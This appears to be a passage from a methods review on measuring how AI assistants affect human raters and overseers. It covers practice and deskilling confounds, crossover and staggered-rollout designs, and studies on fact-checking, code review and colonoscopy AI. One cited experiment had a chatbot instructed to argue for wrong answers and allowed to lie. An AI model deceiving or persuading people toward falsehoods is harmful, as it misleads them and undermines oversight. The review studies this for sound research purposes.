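Raters who have checked two hundred sentences like the one about the Eiffel Tower search faster and know to ask which event a date belongs to. This is a practice effect, and it occurs even without an assistant. Raters whose assistant quotes good sources may also learn which websites to consult, and they will still know this when the assistant is gone. They may learn when to trust the assistant, perhaps finding that it is reliable on dates but not on names, which is useful only while they have it. Raters who leave the searching to the assistant may lose the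 skill or habit of searching for themselves.

The assistance effect is the difference the assistant makes with skill held equal. A simple comparison lets skill vary, and the direction of the error depends on who works when:

| Change in the rater | Baseline first, assistant later | Assistant first, baseline later | Separate groups at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice at the task | Overstates the effect | Understates it | Cancels out if both groups practise equally |
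| Learning from what the assistant shows | Overstates it | Understates it | Overstates it |
| Loss of skill from leaning on the assistant | Understates it | Overstates it | Understates it |

Learning when to trust the assistant changes only the assisted scores, whether participants work with or without it first. In a one-hour test, participants have barely used the assistant, and their accuracy with it may rise or fall with more experience.

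Large studies can mix all of these changes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the same person could work with assistance on one dataset and without it on another. The researchers did not estimate order effects separately, so their results include any habits that people carried from one dataset to the other.

### Successive waves of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues recruited the raters for their fact-checking study from one pool on Prolific, in several waves. In the first, 475 people judged all 1,918 sentences without help. The second was the ten-group experiment on the harder sentences. In a smaller third wave, 264 people gave additional verdicts after seeing search results and evidence. The last wave used all 1,918 sentences again, under four conditions: no assistance, search results and evidence, and two fuller displays, one of which showed everything the assistant produced.

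Unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in the last. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, their accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the last.

| Accuracy on the 280 hard sentences | No assistance | Search results and evidence | Everything the assistant produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second wave | 67.3% | 73.3% | No significant change |
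| Third wave | Not tested | 75.1% | Not tested |
| Last wave | 74.1% | No significant change | 70.0% |

These figures are averages of individual verdicts. Majority votes would make the trend harder to see, because the average number of ratings per sentence fell from about 5.5 in the first wave to 3.6 in the last. Majority accuracy on all sentences was 85.8% in the last wave, up either 5.2 or 1.1 points from the first, depending on which of the paper's two first-wave figures one uses.

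Suppose the researchers had saved money in the last wave by leaving out the unassisted group and reusing the baseline from the second. The fullest display would then have scored 70.0% against 67.3%, an apparent gain of 2.7 points. Against people who worked without help in the same wave, it lost 4.1 points (*p* = 0.004). The two answers differ by the 6.8 points that the baseline had risen in the meantime:

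apparent gain = assistance effect + rise in the baseline = −4.1 + 6.8 = +2.7

An organisation that measures its reviewers in spring, gives them an assistant and measures them again in autumn can mistake what the reviewers learned in between for an effect of the assistant. Adding more reviewers would make the estimate more precise but no less misleading.

Practice can also change the effect of assistance. The assistant was right on 60.5% of the hard sentences, so a typical rater who copied it every time would have lost 6.8 percentage points of accuracy in the second wave and 13.6 in the last. A display that encourages raters to copy the assistant should therefore harm better raters more. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason, and they expect that designers will need to adapt the assistance as raters improve.

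Their claim that evidence stopped helping is less certain than their finding that the fullest display did harm. It rests on the gain from evidence being statistically significant in one wave but not in another. Judging by the published coefficients, evidence still added one or two points in the last wave, compared with six in the second, and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

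### Why the baseline may have risen

Jain and colleagues attribute the higher baseline to practice, the obvious explanation, but they compared the averages of whole waves and did not follow individual raters. The average can also rise because weaker raters leave. In a pool where half the raters are right 65% of the time and the other half 85%, the average is 75%. If four in five of the weaker raters drop out and all the stronger ones stay, the average rises to nearly 82% without anybody learning anything.

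Raters may also have gained their experience elsewhere. The pool had worked on other teams' factuality tasks between waves, and the paper gives this as one reason for collecting a new baseline. Better search engines or AI tools that raters used on their own could also have raised accuracy.

Raters may also have taken more care. They completed 25.2 sentences an hour in the first wave, and an average of 13.0 across the four conditions of the last. Three of those conditions included assistance, which slows people down. But unless the assisted groups averaged only about nine sentences an hour, the unassisted raters must have slowed down too. Some of their improvement may come from spending longer on each sentence.

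Remembering particular sentences probably explains little. If the software assigned sentences at random, a participant in all three earlier waves would have seen only about one in nine of the hard sentences before.

Earlier contact with the assistant is a harder problem. Nine of the ten groups in the second wave had used it, as had everyone in the third, and people could join more than one condition in the last wave. Some of the "unassisted" raters at the end may have learned from the assistant where to look and what to check, which would raise the baseline and make the assistant appear less useful than it was. The 4.1-point loss is much better evidence than the 2.7-point gain, but it does not come from a clean comparison between randomly assigned groups.

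### The two-point headline

The best-known result of the same study also compares votes from different waves. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and sent the other 280 (14.6% of the set) to people. The combined system was right on 89.3% of all sentences when it used majority votes from unassisted raters, and on 91.3% when it used votes from raters who saw evidence. The unassisted votes came from the first wave and the assisted ones from the third, which was open to everyone who had taken part before.

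On the 280 sentences, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time in the first wave and 84.5% in the third. These sentences make up 14.6% of the total, so the 13.2-point rise adds 1.9 points overall, which is nearly all of the headline gain. The evidence may account for little of it. When both groups worked in the last wave, the system scored 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without, or 89.9% and 89.7% when it used individual verdicts instead of votes.

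The second wave suggests a larger benefit from showing evidence. Its six-point gain on the hard sentences, again measured against unassisted raters working at the same time, would be worth about 0.9 points across the whole set. Comparisons within a wave therefore support a gain of between 0.2 and 0.9 points from showing evidence. The published two-point difference has a *p*-value of 0.001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out the raters' greater practice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may partly explain why accuracy was so high in the third wave.

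### Feedback between two rounds of programming

Events outside the study could have affected the fact-checkers between waves. *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with 36 programmers, found an even larger change within one session. Participants did two rounds of three tasks. Each round had one correct solution, one visible failure and one silent defect, which passed the checks the software ran. Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second.

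Participants did about as much checking in both rounds, going beyond the compulsory check on about 92% of these tasks each time. Their checks became better aimed, and the share who produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%. They also read the results better, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks.

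Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out, and many learned that code they had approved was wrong. One said the feedback suggested "there might be a trap in the questions" and led to more thorough checking. Every participant got this feedback, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of ordinary practice. The second round also repeated the order of conditions from the first, so an alert participant could have guessed where the next hidden defect would be. The researchers name learning, the choice of task and position in the session as possible explanations.

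If the researchers had introduced a new checking tool in the second round, anyone comparing the two rounds would have credited the tool with up to 24 points of improvement that it did not cause. Participants' confidence ratings would not have revealed the mistake, since their average on the silent-defect tasks barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

The extra vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is at most weak evidence that a single success can restore trust after a failure.

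### Learning how far to trust the assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of learning directly. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, one version always defended the right answer and another always defended the wrong one. In the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant.

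In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. At the end, 95% gave in to the chatbot that had been right so far and 61% to the one that had been wrong. In the second experiment, which left out the feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. The experiments ran at different times, so a difference between their participants could have caused the contrast. The waves of fact-checkers have the same weakness.

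The third experiment removed that weakness by assigning feedback at random. It also made persuasion harder. The fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of participants who abandoned their correct answer after a conversation:

| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
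|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on the chatbot with the bad record. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Some participants in the second experiment sensed a problem, and on average they rated the bad chatbot as wrong more often than the good one, but they still followed it just as readily.

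Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in a chatbot starts high and changes mostly by falling after they see mistakes, rather than by rising after they see successes. In the first experiment, the share of participants persuaded by a consistently wrong chatbot fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. The evidence on whether successes build trust is less clear. In a fourth experiment, an exploratory comparison found that a good record raised a chatbot's success rate from 74% to 90%, but the planned comparison found no significant rise.

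The 67% in the table is the most worrying figure for oversight. These participants had learned, correctly, that the chatbot was reliable, and this made them more likely to give up a right answer when the chatbot was wrong. A rater who knows an assistant's average accuracy still doesn't know which of its answers to doubt. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task about art. People who did better on five items with misleading advice tended to do worse on 19 items with correct advice. This is what one would expect if they differed in how much they trusted the AI overall and had little ability to tell its good advice from its bad.

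These experiments provide limited evidence about professional raters because the chatbot was told to persuade and allowed to lie, participants could not look anything up, and five conversations are very few. A fact-checker with a search engine gets some feedback from the sources, even if nobody supplies the right answer. But the results do show that a test's outcome can depend heavily on whether raters are told their scores. If raters see their scores in the test but not on the job, they will distrust a bad assistant during the test but may follow it at work.

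Participants start this learning again when the assistant changes. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* also describes an experiment in which the researchers lowered the AI's quality partway through. Performance dropped sharply and then partly recovered, so the harm such a study reports depends on how soon after the change it measures performance.

### Leaning on the assistant

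Suppose a company gives its reviewers an assistant for six months, then switches it off for a week and counts the fall in accuracy as the assistant's benefit. If using the assistant has weakened the reviewers' own skills, the company will count that harm as part of the benefit.

A four-week study of fake news shows how much the timing of the baseline can matter. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether headlines with pictures were real. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items alone, judged them again after discussing them with a chatbot, and then judged four new items without help. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points on average, but its task was easy because the researchers had removed the six items out of 55 that it got wrong.

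Between the first session and the last, accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points. Accuracy at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 higher). Using the end-of-session scores as the baseline would therefore make the chatbot's advantage appear to grow by 8.5 points more than using the start-of-session scores.

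Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness after the conversations explains part of the steeper fall. The study had no group that worked without AI for four weeks, so the decline may have other causes, such as boredom. The analysis also covered only 67 of the 105 people recruited, because 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The scores from the start of each session measure lasting skill better, and they show no clear loss and no sign of learning.

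Experiments with a control group give stronger evidence of a short-term loss. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people worked on reading problems with AI help and 83 worked without it. After the help was removed, the first group solved fewer of the remaining problems than the second and skipped more. The skipping suggests a loss of patience as well as skill, but the test took place only minutes later, so it can't show whether either loss lasts until the next day.

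People may not notice that they lose the benefit of AI help when the help is removed. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied a game scored by how many of 64 discs a player holds at the end. Players with AI help finished with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for those without. In later rounds without AI, the previously assisted players had no reliable advantage but still rated their own success higher. Those who had scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). One possible explanation is that weak players relied on the AI most. Whatever the cause, a manager who picks raters by their assisted scores could end up with the people least able to correct the assistant.

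Evidence of longer-term loss is mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The fall is large, but patients, staff or workload may also have changed between the two periods. The review also covers an experiment in which pupils with unrestricted AI help did better in mathematics practice but worse in a later test without AI. According to *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), that loss depends on how the statistical analysis handles the small number of groups in the experiment.

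The form of help seems to matter. In the mathematics experiment, a tutor designed to guide pupils through the work largely avoided the later loss. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) argues that what matters is whether the AI preserves or replaces the thinking people learn from. An assistant that shows evidence and leaves the verdict to the rater might therefore protect skill better than one that gives the answer, although none of these experiments tested that on people who oversee AI. Trattner also cites a decision-making experiment in which AI improved performance while it was available, and the researchers detected neither lost skill nor learning afterwards.

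## Designs that separate assistance from learning

An unassisted group that works alongside the assisted one for the whole study helps researchers avoid mistaking the effects of practice for those of assistance. Jain and colleagues avoided reporting a false gain because their last wave included such a group. Raters also need new items in every round, with the item sets swapped between groups so that no round gets all the hard ones.

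Even with these precautions, assistance slows fact-checkers down, so the assisted group may judge fewer items in the same amount of time and get less practice. Giving everyone the same number of items fixes that, but the assisted group then spends longer on the task.

A harder problem is that, after some weeks, the groups may differ in skill as well as in access to the assistant. If the assisted raters score 77% and the unassisted raters 74%, the assistant may be adding three points to skills that are intact, or seven points to skills that have fallen by four. In the second case, the assisted raters' accuracy will drop to 70% whenever the assistant is unavailable.

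### The two-period crossover

In a two-period crossover, a randomly chosen half of the raters work with the assistant in the first period and without it in the second. The other half do the reverse. Let *b* be unassisted accuracy at the start, τ the assistance effect, π the practice effect gained by the second period, and λ the carryover from assisted work to later unassisted work. The expected scores are:

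| | First period | Second period | Assisted minus unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted first | *b* + τ | *b* + π + λ | τ − π − λ |
| Unassisted first | *b* | *b* + π + τ | τ + π |

The usual estimate of the assistance effect is the average of the two differences:

[(τ − π − λ) + (τ + π)] ÷ 2 = τ − λ/2

Practice counts against the assistant in one half of the study and in its favour in the other, so it cancels. Carryover affects only the raters who had the assistant first, so half of it stays in the estimate. Here are the results for a starting accuracy of 70%, a practice effect of five points and a true assistance effect of six:

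| Carryover (λ) | Assisted first | Unassisted first | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 (the assistant taught something) | 76%, then 79% | 70%, then 81% | 4 points |
| 0 | 76%, then 75% | 70%, then 81% | 6 points |
| −4 (the assistant weakened skill) | 76%, then 71% | 70%, then 81% | 8 points |

Medical researchers often use this design. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook on reviewing medical evidence, note that carryover usually makes a treatment look weaker than it is, typically because some of the benefit lasts into the second period. In tests of AI assistance, the error can easily go the other way, because the more an assistant erodes its users' skills, the worse they do later without it and the more useful it appears.

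Practice effects cancel only if the two groups count equally. If 60% of the raters had the assistant first and the researchers averaged everyone's difference, the estimate with no carryover would be 5 points instead of 6. Uneven dropout can create the same imbalance even if the groups started equal. Researchers can correct for it by averaging each group separately and then averaging the two results, or by including the period in the statistical model.

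### Why testing for carryover doesn't help much

The crossover also allows an estimate of carryover, from the sum of each rater's two scores. The expected total is 2*b* + τ + π + λ for raters assisted first and 2*b* + τ + π for the rest, so the difference is λ. But this estimate compares different people, so it is affected by the differences in skill that the crossover was meant to remove. Those differences are also doubled, because each rater's skill counts in both scores.

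The carryover estimate is much less precise than the estimate of the assistance effect. With 50 raters who each judge 18 items with help and 18 without, and a correlation of 0.05 between judgements by the same rater, as in the earlier sample-size example, the standard error is about 2.1 points for the assistance effect and 7.2 for the carryover. A carryover of four points would produce a statistically significant result only about 9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take about 1,250 raters. A non-significant test in a study of ordinary size is therefore little evidence that carryover is absent.

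Researchers once used a test for carryover to choose their analysis. If carryover was significant, they discarded the second period and compared the groups on the first. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) advise against the test in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting guideline for crossover trials, and cite a proof that the two-step method gives biased answers. For example, if there is no carryover but the raters who get the assistant first happen to be four points more skilled, their totals across the two periods are eight points higher, which looks like a large carryover. The researchers then use only the first period, where the difference in skill makes a six-point effect look like ten. The ordinary crossover estimate would have been six.

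Keeping both periods and subtracting the estimated carryover doesn't help either. Adding half the difference in totals back to the crossover estimate gives exactly the first-period difference, so the second period contributes nothing to the estimate. In simulations reported in *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors*, a model with a carryover term likewise had no more power than a comparison of the first period alone.

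The totals could also differ because the assistant helps beginners more than practised raters. If it adds six points for beginners but only two for practised raters, the totals will differ by four points even if nobody learned or forgot anything because of the assistant. A two-period crossover cannot distinguish this from carryover, as Dwan and colleagues explain. In the fact-checkers' results, the benefit of evidence appeared to shrink as the raters improved, so this explanation is hard to dismiss.

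### What a washout can remove

A washout is a gap between periods that lets the first treatment wear off. For a drug, the required length depends on its half-life. Dwan and colleagues quote a trial with a two-week washout, which was at least five half-lives of either drug and would leave no more than about 3% in the body.

No one knows how long skills and habits take to fade. A washout period of a day or a week may remove tiredness after a long session, or the impatience people show just after losing AI help, but it won't make raters forget which websites they learned from the assistant to trust. Rest won't restore a lost skill either, although practice without help might. Raters may also use other AI tools during the break. Anyone who plans a washout therefore has to decide what raters will do during it and ask the same of both groups.

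If a break is impractical, researchers can keep people working and ignore the first results after the switch, for example the first 10 of 40 items. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* calls this an analytic washout and points out that it relies on untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts.

Lasting carryover is likely when the periods last weeks, when the raters are novices, or when the assistant explains its reasoning and so may teach them. In those cases, the safest course is to decide in advance to use only data from the first period. In the example with 50 raters, this would roughly double the standard error of the assistance effect to 4.2 points, and restoring the original precision would take almost 200 raters. A crossover remains a good choice for experienced raters in short sessions, who have little time to learn or forget anything.

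### Four groups

In a four-group design, researchers randomly assign raters to train with or without the assistant, then randomly assign them again to take a test with or without it. Two groups switch conditions, as in the crossover. The other two stay in the same condition throughout and provide the comparison that the crossover lacks.

| | Tested without assistance | Tested with assistance |
|---|---|---|
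| **Trained without assistance** | 74% | 76% |
| **Trained with assistance** | 70% | 77% |

These invented results support several estimates of the assistant's effect. Its immediate benefit for raters who have never used it is 76 − 74 = 2 points. Training with it lowers unassisted accuracy by 74 − 70 = 4 points. The total effect of adopting it is 77 − 74 = 3 points, the gain of raters who trained with the assistant and still have it over raters who have never had it.

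An organisation that measured the benefit by switching the assistant off for a week would get 77 − 70 = 7 points. Only two of those points are the immediate benefit. Four come from lost skill, and one (77 − 76) comes from having learned to work with the assistant.

The total effect also depends on the assistant's availability. If it is available for a share *a* of the items, accuracy after adoption is 77*a* + 70(1 − *a*) percent, which is below the 74% accuracy of raters who never had it when *a* is less than 57%. Average accuracy may understate how much the loss of skill matters, because raters need their own skill most on items the assistant gets wrong. Researchers should therefore split all four scores by whether the assistant was right. To do this, they need to record its verdicts on the items the unassisted groups rate, without showing those groups the verdicts.

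"Skill lost" in this table can mean either that everyone started at 74% and raters with the assistant declined, or that everyone started at 70% and only raters without it improved. A short unassisted test before the training shows which happened. It also reduces the number of raters needed, which is large. With 36 test items per rater and the same correlation as before, reliably detecting a four-point loss takes about 160 raters in each group.

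The training should cover the same material in every group. Raters who train without the assistant but take the test with it also need a few minutes to learn the interface, or their unfamiliarity with it will make the assistant look less helpful than it is.

### Tests after a delay

An unassisted test given immediately after training measures both lasting and temporary changes. A second test some weeks later shows which changes persist. Because taking the first test gives raters practice, in a careful study some raters take only the later one. Researchers also need to check whether raters used AI for similar work in the meantime.

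In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) argues for testing people months later, without help, on new claims about topics they have not practised. One of the paper's examples is the claim that a sports drink helps adults who do not exercise regularly, when the only trial used trained athletes. Someone who copied the assistant's verdict may remember that the evidence was insufficient, so a test that reuses this claim would not distinguish them from someone who worked out why. The second person can check whether any study covered the right people, including one that tested a reading app only on children.

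Trattner also predicts that people may retain less after working with an assistant they believe is always right than with one they know makes mistakes, because they check the first one less. So far only simulations support this. If the prediction is right, researchers may learn little from a test with a weak assistant about what raters will retain after working with a better one.

### Staggered rollouts

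An organisation that intends to give every team an assistant can still measure its effect by randomising the order in which teams receive it. In this staggered rollout, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, all teams start without the assistant and all eventually get it.

The trap is that assisted work happens later on average. In the following example, four teams improve by two points a month through practice, and the assistant adds three points:

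| Month | Unassisted teams | Their accuracy | Assisted teams | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 70% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 72% | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 74% | 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 1 | 76% | 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 0 | – | 4 | 81% |

Averaged over all team-months, accuracy is 79% with assistance and 72% without, an apparent gain of seven points. Comparing teams within the same month gives the correct gain of three points. Months 1 and 5 contribute nothing to this comparison. Higgins and colleagues also warn about time trends in medical trials of this kind. A real study would need far more than four teams, because with so few, one unusually good team could decide the result.

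A rollout also doesn't measure how well people perform unassisted after they have used the assistant for a while. Giving every team a short test without the assistant at each step would measure this, and would show whether teams that received the assistant early are falling behind those still waiting for it.

### Switching assistance off at random

Once everyone has the assistant, an organisation can switch it off for a random share of live work, such as one item in ten. Because the selection is random, the difference between assisted and unassisted accuracy measures what the assistant adds for its current users, which would be seven points in the four-group example. This shows how accuracy would change if the assistant failed tomorrow, but not whether adopting it was a good idea.

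Tracking the unassisted score over time can reveal declining skill, but only slowly. If a team judges 1,000 items a week and a tenth are unassisted, the standard error of the weekly score is between four and five points, even with a reference answer for all 100. Pooling ten weeks of scores reduces it to about 1.5 points, before any allowance for differences between raters. Attributing a decline to lost skill also requires a comparison with people who don't use the assistant, since the work itself may have become harder.

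Because raters can tell when the assistant is off, some will take more care, and others will put the item aside until the assistant returns, as developers did in METR's study when they had to work without AI. The software should record skipped and delayed items, and the analysis should count each item under its randomly assigned condition. Switching the assistant off for whole days instead of single items makes avoidance harder, but adds differences between days. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 guideline for trials that switch whole groups back and forth between conditions, recommends that researchers report the number and length of the periods and how they considered carryover.

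Random switch-off could fill a gap described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Controlled studies can measure skill but are small, while data on AI use at work cover huge numbers of people but do not show how skilled they are. The unassisted items may also help preserve skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter to a medical journal, recommends scheduling "AI-off" practice for doctors and auditing their performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

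### Learning a coding library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic that compared people who had learned with and without an AI assistant. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

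The group that had used AI scored lower (*p* = 0.010), averaging 50% against 67% in Anthropic's summary. That 17-point gap looks slightly too high, because the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or 15 percentage points. Judging by the published effect size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 27 percentage points. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

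Much of the design came from four pilot studies. In the first, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% still did so after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because participants with AI completed more tasks and so saw more of the material on the quiz.

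The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill closest to oversight. Participants without AI had run into more errors and solved them alone, which may explain the difference, but this analysis was exploratory. The comparison of different ways of using the assistant was also exploratory. Seven people who asked only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. Participants chose their own approach, so the scores may differ because more capable or curious programmers chose to ask about concepts.

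The trial covers the two cells of the four-group table in which people are tested without assistance. It shows that people learned less of something new, but it does not show that they lost a skill they already had. It also cannot show how the two groups would have performed on later Trio tasks with AI available. The quiz followed within minutes, so the gap may have narrowed or widened afterwards. Participants were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged them to delegate.

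Other experiments suggest that the result depends on what AI assistance is compared with and on the form it takes. Trattner describes a preregistered experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew about as much as consultants who had used ordinary online resources. In three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, also described by Trattner, people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw both a recommendation and an explanation, they learned no more than when they were only told whether they were right. These experiments are some of the best evidence that withholding the recommendation protects learning, although judging meals is very different from checking AI outputs.

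In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available at a randomly set cost, and then without it again. Lower costs led to more requests for help, and people who requested help did worse in the final phase. They may have done worse partly because weaker solvers asked for help more often. Comparing final scores between people who faced different costs would avoid this problem, because the costs were set at random. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a possible remedy, metacognitive feedback, which makes people think about how they are working. The feedback reduced how much thinking they handed over to an assistant.

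### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose a skill they already have is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, and each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the software was then on or off depending on the date. The researchers looked back at about three months before and three months after it was introduced and recorded how many examinations found at least one adenoma.

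| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

These are three of the four cells in the four-group table, but the first comes from an earlier period. The random switch-off suggests that AI added about three points, though a simple 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7.5. Detection without AI fell six points between the two periods (interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection with AI was also lower than before the clinics had any AI, but that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for patient characteristics.

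Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials would have exaggerated the benefit of AI if doctors alternated between working with and without it, and alternating made them worse at working without it. This corresponds to a negative λ in the crossover formula.

The comparison over time is the weak point, because patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier and later periods. The later patients were younger (a median of 59 years, against 62), which should have lowered detection, since doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised detection. Adjusting for age and sex left the estimated decline almost unchanged. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the analysis could not fully adjust for that or for any other difference the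 clinics did not record.

Working conditions also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. The clinics did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so the study cannot show whether they were hurrying. Detection also fell most at the two clinics where it had started highest, as would happen if their rates that autumn had been unusually high by chance.

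*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another published objection, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either adenomas per examination or the detection of advanced adenomas. Neither result is strong evidence against a loss of skill. Adenomas per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the main outcome (21%). Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall at all, but they were so rare that the study could not have ruled out a fall of a fifth.

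Comparison with clinics that did not introduce AI that winter would have addressed most of these objections, since the change in season and the end of screening would have affected those clinics too. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and colleagues said the study was designed to generate hypotheses.

### A Norwegian follow-up

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. A later trial with a different design did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm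 or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for patient characteristics and other factors, neither group performed significantly differently after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below this interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although a smaller one is possible. The comparison is inexact because the two studies counted different growths.

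The trial cannot show whether using AI reduced the doctors' unaided skill, because everyone went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors' last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did only 14 to 25 examinations after AI was removed. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, and if they were ignoring it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about learning over time in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

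Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, a long washout would remove the effect that matters to an organisation whose staff use AI most days and occasionally have to work without it.

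Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. A simple two-period crossover would measure loss of skill poorly, because the loss is a carryover effect, which this design estimates imprecisely. A more informative trial would randomly assign some clinics to keep AI off throughout and others to alternate between using AI and working without it, then compare the examinations that both groups did without AI in the same months. The same design would work for teams that check AI outputs.

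## Measuring influence where no right answer exists

Many oversight judgements have no right answer. Careful raters can disagree about whether a chatbot's joke is offensive, and competent analysts can prefer different ways of estimating whether a programme worked. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that such decisions often depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. Researchers cannot score these judgements for accuracy or count cases of over-reliance, because no recommendation is simply wrong.

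When a question has no right answer, researchers can still measure an assistant's influence by randomly choosing which defensible option it recommends and counting how often raters choose that option. Because the recommendation is random, it doesn't depend on the merits of the options or on what a rater already thought. If raters who receive opposite recommendations choose differently by more than chance would produce, the recommendations caused the difference.

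### A coin flip behind the advice

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this design with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. Some of the cooperative's members had chosen to join an advisory service, and its board had to decide whether to roll the service out to everyone or discontinue it. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4% but had not said how to measure it.

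The participants had to make four analytical decisions before the final recommendation. Turner (2026) reproduces the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the share of participants who followed the agent on each decision.

| Decision | Two defensible options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
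| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
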